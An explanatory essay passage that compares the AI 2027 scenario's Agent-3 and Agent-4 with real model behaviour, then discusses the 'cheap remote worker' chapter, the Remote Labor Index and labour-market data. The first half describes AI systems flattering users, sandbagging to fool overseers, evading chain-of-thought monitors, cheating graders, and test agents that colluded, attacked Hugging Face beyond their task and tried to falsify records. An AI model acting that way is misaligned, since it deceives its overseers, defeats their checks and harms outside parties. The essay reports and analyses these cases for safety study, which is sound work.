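They can tell the difference only if they know independently which reports are true. They know this for well-defined machine learning tasks, where Agent-3 passes the honesty tests, but not for philosophical questions, where it tells users what they want to hear. When asked about politics, it repeats the typical view of news sources and educated elites, unless it knows that the user believes something else. When asked about the AI race, it mentions "serious theoretical concerns" but adds that current methods seem to be working well so far, so OpenBrain is getting flattery about whether its models are safe.

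OpenBrain also tries tests that don't require knowing the right answer. It erases Agent-3's memory and asks the same question again in a different way, or presents the same plan first as OpenBrain's and then as a competitor's. Conflicting answers reveal a bias, but the test misses the bias if Agent-3 makes the same flattering mistake both times. The staff also set up honeypots, situations in which Agent-3 appears to be free to misbehave without anyone noticing, but it is smart enough to suspect them. They also deliberately create misaligned models to study. Some of these behave well throughout training and testing but very differently in real use.

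An aligned model, a flatterer and a patient schemer would thus all behave well in OpenBrain's tests. AI 2027 tells readers that Agent-3 is not plotting, and they have no other way to know. Most of the staff who know about Agent-3 assume it has internalised the Spec correctly, because nothing specific points to another explanation.

### Agent-3 as overseer

A model that isn't plotting can still do a lot of damage if the company relies on its judgement. OpenBrain has Agent-3 help align Agent-4, and Agent-3 more or less tries to align it to the Spec. It fails for the same reasons the human staff did. It can't reliably tell success from failure, and the decision-makers are unwilling to give up enough performance for safety.

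Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then goes through much more intensive training, with copies of both models scoring its behaviour. It soon learns exactly how to look good to Agent-3, which can't read Agent-4's neuralese any better than people can read Agent-3's. Agent-3's honeypots are also shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. Agent-3 completes the assignment without thinking hard about whether the results give people an accurate picture, though it isn't sabotaging the tests.

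Even so, Agent-3 finds some of the best evidence against Agent-4. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks. Noise should normally make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Agent-4 had foreseen such a test and, to hide this, also underperformed on some unrelated tasks, but it picked the wrong ones. Probes, which look for patterns of internal activity associated with bad behaviour, also suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to.

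The probes sometimes raise false alarms, so none of this is proof. AI 2027 considers it very plausible that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4.

In the slowdown ending by the AI Futures Project, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, catches the isolated copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts Agent-4 down. It then restarts older models, including Agent-3, and uses them to help build Safer-1, which reasons in English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then. It is still misaligned, because its training is largely the same, but people can read its thoughts and would quickly notice any serious plotting.

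The difference between Agent-4 and Safer-1 suggests that *AI 2027* treats hidden reasoning as at least as serious a concern as bad goals. This ending also requires Agent-4 to accept being shut down. A later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, considers it plausible that Agent-4 would fight back.

### A lasting condition or a stage?

In the story, more training turns a copy of Agent-3 into a schemer. Agent-3 itself just does its job and doesn't scheme, mainly because it doesn't reflect on its goals. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors imagined an AI with many competing drives that eventually becomes capable enough to ask how they fit together, much as people do when they think about philosophy. If this is right, getting better at thinking is enough to make an AI like Agent-3 more dangerous.

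But Lifland also said that the team had no model for this progression like the one it had for takeoff speeds. The team worked it out on a whiteboard, and the assumption that alignment would fail was probably just the median view of its members from the start. He said he was generally confused about how likely alignment is to go well.

Kokotajlo's supplement also gives some reasons why the condition might last. One is that the model might reach an "if-else compromise", pursuing one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. For example, Agent-3 might obey the Spec in the 5% of cases where it is explicit and unambiguous, and otherwise do whatever earns reward. He compares this with a company that won't do anything blatantly at odds with its lofty mission, but chooses profit whenever the matter is debatable. A model like this would flatter and cut corners, but it would not sabotage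 its developer's research, because that would plainly break the rules.

Kokotajlo also expects a model's goals to change more slowly as training goes on, so they might settle before it starts to scheme. Whether it schemes later would depend on how strongly the Spec had emphasised honesty and how far training had distorted it.

The three full-time authors each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in the behaviour of an AI like Agent-3. The columns add up to more than 100% because several goals can matter at once.

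| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Spec says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward itself | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that usually lead to reward, such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| An if-else compromise between goals | 80% | 90% | 80% |

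All three expect some kind of if-else compromise, but their estimates for reward differ tenfold. The difference matters for whether Agent-3's condition is safe, because a model that wants reward behaves well as long as good behaviour scores well, but also has a reason to attack whatever scores it.

### What real models do

Real models already do much of what AI 2027 describes in Agent-3. AI 2027 cites research showing that models sometimes know the citations they invent are fake, and attributes the inventing to human raters who preferred answers with citations. It also cites an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system, and researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their chain of thought.

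METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. In one incident, an agent that had cheated widened a confidence interval to make its result look plausible to human reviewers. This is very similar to Agent-3's p-hacking. About 25 of the 44 incidents in the report involved deception, but all 44 were cases of misbehaviour, so we can't infer from this how often models deceive people in ordinary use.

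The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another, although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seemed to want to learn how the scoring worked more than to steal the answers. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got their results.

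These agents' motive fits Agent-3, since they wanted a good score and showed no sign of a larger plan, but their conduct was closer to Agent-4's. They knew the attack was outside their assigned task, worked together, and tried to deceive the people testing them. A model can evidently work against its developer without any long-term goal of its own, so "not adversarial" is less reassuring than it sounds. The incident also came earlier than the story would suggest, since its models before Agent-3 are mostly aligned. On the other hand, most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these experiments never joined in, and a hacking test with impossible tasks is an unusually strong temptation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, still called the incident a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

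METR could work out the motive because it had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. If the agents had reasoned in neuralese, METR would have had to guess the motive from their actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this works best for models trained to reason at length before they answer, because the text can then be part of the computation.

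Leading models still write out much of their reasoning, but this may be changing. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), part of OpenAI's Astra runs the same layers repeatedly, so some of its reasoning never appears as text. This is a much smaller step than Agent-3's neuralese. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, notes that repeating layers does not in itself suppress the chain of thought, and that a larger model would also do more hidden computation. A model that runs 20 layers four times can take about as many hidden steps as a model with 80 layers, but it must still write a token afterward.

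Astra's chain of thought is less dependable than its predecessor's. OpenAI found that Astra models could evade its monitors, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". But OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenBrain faces the same combination with Agent-3, which misbehaves less often in tests while its overseers become less able to see why.

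## What is the cheap remote worker moment, and how close is it?

In the July 2027 chapter of AI 2027, titled "The Cheap Remote Worker", OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public after keeping Agent-3 in-house for four months. Agent-3-mini is less capable than Agent-3, but it is ten times cheaper and "still better than the typical OpenBrain employee". OpenBrain also announces that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people). It is responding to other American companies, which have begun releasing models that approach the one OpenBrain was using in January. These companies also push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain has the President's support.

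OpenBrain makes Agent-3-mini by distillation, training a cheaper model to reproduce Agent-3's results. A smaller model is cheaper to run because the chip reads less from memory for each token. If the tenfold saving came entirely from size, Agent-3-mini would have about 1 trillion parameters and fill half a terabyte instead of Agent-3's 5. Dean expects distillation to shrink the best models too, from 10 trillion parameters in early 2027 to 2 trillion by the end of the year, even as they become far more capable.

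### A title without a definition

AI 2027 uses the phrase "cheap remote worker" only as a chapter title and never defines it. Dean writes of "drop-in remote workers" as a product, also without a definition. The story's description of Agent-3-mini doesn't make the meaning clear either, because a model can be ten times cheaper than Agent-3 and still cost more than a person, and one that outperforms an AI company's staff may be a poor architect or bookkeeper.

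A usable test would need four conditions. An employer could buy the AI on the open market, and it would

- do the work at least as well as a typical person in the job,
- cost far less than that person's wage, including failed attempts and the time spent checking,
- handle most of the jobs that people do entirely on a computer, and
- need no more supervision than a new colleague.

Agent-3-mini would easily meet the condition on price. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain spends about $20 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2027, including $1.2 billion (6%) to run its AI researchers. If that pays for the story's 200,000 copies of Agent-3, each costs $6,000 a quarter, or about $2.70 an hour. Each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so an hour's worth of human thinking costs about 9 cents. Agent-3-mini would bring this down to about 1 cent. Even if several copies had to work together and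 OpenBrain charged many times its costs, few human workers could compete on price.

### Why OpenBrain holds back, and why it sells

OpenBrain could sell its best model earlier, but the chips that serve customers can't also run research. It doesn't release Agent-2 in January, officially because the model is dangerous. According to AI 2027, OpenBrain also wants to focus on its own research, and further training is still improving the model quickly. Distilling Agent-3 lets the company serve customers without slowing its research.

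Dean's forecast shows the same priorities. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power.

| Period | OpenBrain's compute (million H100 equivalents) | Share for research experiments | Share for customers | Compute for customers (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 | 6% | 28% | 1.1 |
| January to March 2027 | 7 | 14% | 20% | 1.4 |
| April to June 2027 | 9 | 21% | 19% | 1.7 |
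| July to September 2027 | 12 | 28% | 18% | 2.2 |
| October to December 2027 | 15 | 35% | 13% | 2.0 |

Customers get a shrinking share of a fast-growing total, so the amount of compute serving them still rises until the autumn. On average they have about 60% more in 2027 than in 2026. Over the same period, Dean expects revenue to triple, from $45 billion to $140 billion, so each chip that serves customers has to earn about twice as much. He expects the growth to come from products such as drop-in remote workers, for which customers will pay high prices. (The scenario itself gives a lower revenue for 2026, $35 billion.)

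FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* works out where such sums could come from. To reach about $100 billion a year by mid-2027, a company like OpenAI would need $62.6 billion from agents that replace or assist workers, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. That revenue would have to grow 125-fold in about two years, while consumer revenue would have to grow only about fourfold. FutureSearch was describing what the scenario would require. In an interview in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, it called OpenAI's own projection of $125 billion by 2029 highly implausible in practice.

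OpenBrain nevertheless has good reasons to sell something in July. It would otherwise lose customers to its rivals' new models, and it has to pay for its compute, which Dean estimates will cost $100 billion for the year.

### What the release changes in the story

Hiring of new programmers nearly stops, while consultants who help businesses adopt AI do better than ever. Investors pour money into startups that build on the new models, and polished video games take only a month to make. Ten per cent of Americans, most of them young, consider an AI "a close friend". But the release is unpopular, and 25% of the public approve of OpenBrain while 60% disapprove. An outside evaluator also finds that a fine-tuned copy of Agent-3-mini could help amateurs work towards a biological weapon.

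By then the public sees only part of what OpenBrain has. The full Agent-3 has already sped up algorithmic progress tenfold, and a superhuman AI researcher is a month away.

### The Remote Labor Index

July 2027 is seven months off, but one benchmark already measures something close to remote work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collects 240 projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, sound editing and data analysis. Most come from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects for which at least two of them think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

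In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an 8-second video where the client had asked for 8 minutes. The six successes were also low-paid jobs, worth a total of $1,720, so the agent earned only 1.2% of the roughly $144,000 on offer.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Some of that improvement came from a better set-up, which gave the agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts until they were good enough or the money ran out. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3%, or 99 projects, for Anthropic's November model. The three other models in its comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%, so a single release roughly doubled the best result.

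A crude extrapolation puts the benchmark close to the scenario's schedule. The ratio of successes to failures rose from 1 to 39 in October 2025 to 99 to 141 in November 2026. That is a 27-fold increase in about 12.5 months, so the ratio doubled about every 2.6 months. At that pace, the automation rate would reach about 85% by July 2027. But this calculation uses only two points, measured with different set-ups, and the remaining projects may be harder in ways the earlier ones weren't.

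Even a perfect score would not show that the cheap remote worker had arrived. The benchmark covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork, and excludes anything that involves talking to the client or working in a team. Each brief also contains all the information needed for the job, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants. On the other hand, the benchmark leaves out back-end programming because evaluators can't easily judge it in a web browser. Current models are comparatively good at programming, so this omission may lower their scores.

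The results also cast doubt on using coding forecasts to predict when a general remote worker will arrive. Time horizons rely on AI failing more often on tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in these results. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. OpenBrain could therefore have a superhuman coder that still couldn't do many ordinary remote jobs.

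### Jobs, opinion and revenue in late 2026

AI 2027 covers the present in its chapter "Late 2026: AI Takes Some Jobs". In it, OpenBrain has just released Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-1. AI has replaced some workers and created jobs for others. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, but people who know how to manage teams of AIs do very well.

Real labour markets show some of this. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Both findings are consistent with employers hiring fewer beginners and keeping their existing staff. But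 ChatGPT came out only in November 2022 and could do little of this work at first, so AI is unlikely to explain the earliest part of the French decline.

Freelancers should be among the first to notice a cheap remote worker, since clients can replace them without firing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This looks more like the scenario's late 2026, when there are new jobs for people who can use AI, than its July 2027.

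In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. These figures aren't directly comparable to the scenario's −35%, which is OpenBrain's net approval, but the company's unpopularity seems one of the safer predictions in the chapter.

Revenue was at first close to Dean's forecast. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current sales rate extended over a full year) topped $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier. If that rate rose steadily, OpenAI would have taken in about $12 billion over the year, compared with the $14 billion Dean forecast. But in February 2026 OpenAI projected revenue of more than $280 billion for 2030. On that path, it would pass $140 billion in about 2029, two years later than Dean forecast. OpenBrain stands for whichever company is ahead, so a faster-growing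 rival could still match the forecast.

### Would the public get it late?

A company might have a cheap remote worker for months before anyone else could use it. In April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, Anthropic gave it to only about 40 organisations. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares this to OpenBrain's decision to hold back Agent-2. Anthropic later launched Fable 5, which it presented as a model of the same class made safe for general use. *Behold Mythos!* puts its price at about half the preview's. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

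The sequence resembles the one from Agent-3 to Agent-3-mini, though the first price cut was twofold instead of tenfold. The motive for the restriction was also different, because Anthropic restricted Mythos over what hackers could do with it. That kind of danger doesn't have to keep a model from doing office work. Fable 5.2 is sold to the public, with safeguards that pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models.

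Competition also discourages companies from delaying a release. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can hold back its models because its rivals are about six months behind. But in Anthropic's own comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%. With rivals this close, a company that kept a good remote worker to itself would soon lose customers to a competitor that sold one. A long delay is more likely if one company pulls far ahead.

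### Reliability and supervision

For ordinary office work, reliability currently seems to be the bigger obstacle. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two in its title, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These tests are the nearest real equivalent to comparing Agent-3-mini with OpenBrain's staff.

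An AI with a low price can still cost an employer more than a person would if its work often has to be redone. Suppose an employer tries the AI first and pays a person the full price, *H*, whenever the AI's work isn't good enough. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the employer avoids paying *pH* on average, so the total cost of running the AI and checking its work must be less than that. For a $200 project, the limit is $5 at a success rate of 2.5%, $32 at 15.8% and $83 at 41.3%. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, so an attempt that used the whole budget would have lost money on the median job.

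Checking the work can also require much of the skill the employer hoped not to pay for. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom as a 3D model and deliver a realistic picture of it. It made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model itself was crude and untextured. A client would have had to open the 3D file to notice. Agent-3 has the same habit of doing what looks good. Having another AI check the work doesn't yet solve the problem, because an automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at about 6%.

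Adoption takes time even in AI 2027, where the technology works. By October 2027, three months after the release of Agent-3-mini, AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by one percentage point in a year but is still well within its historical range. Economists disagree about the effects.
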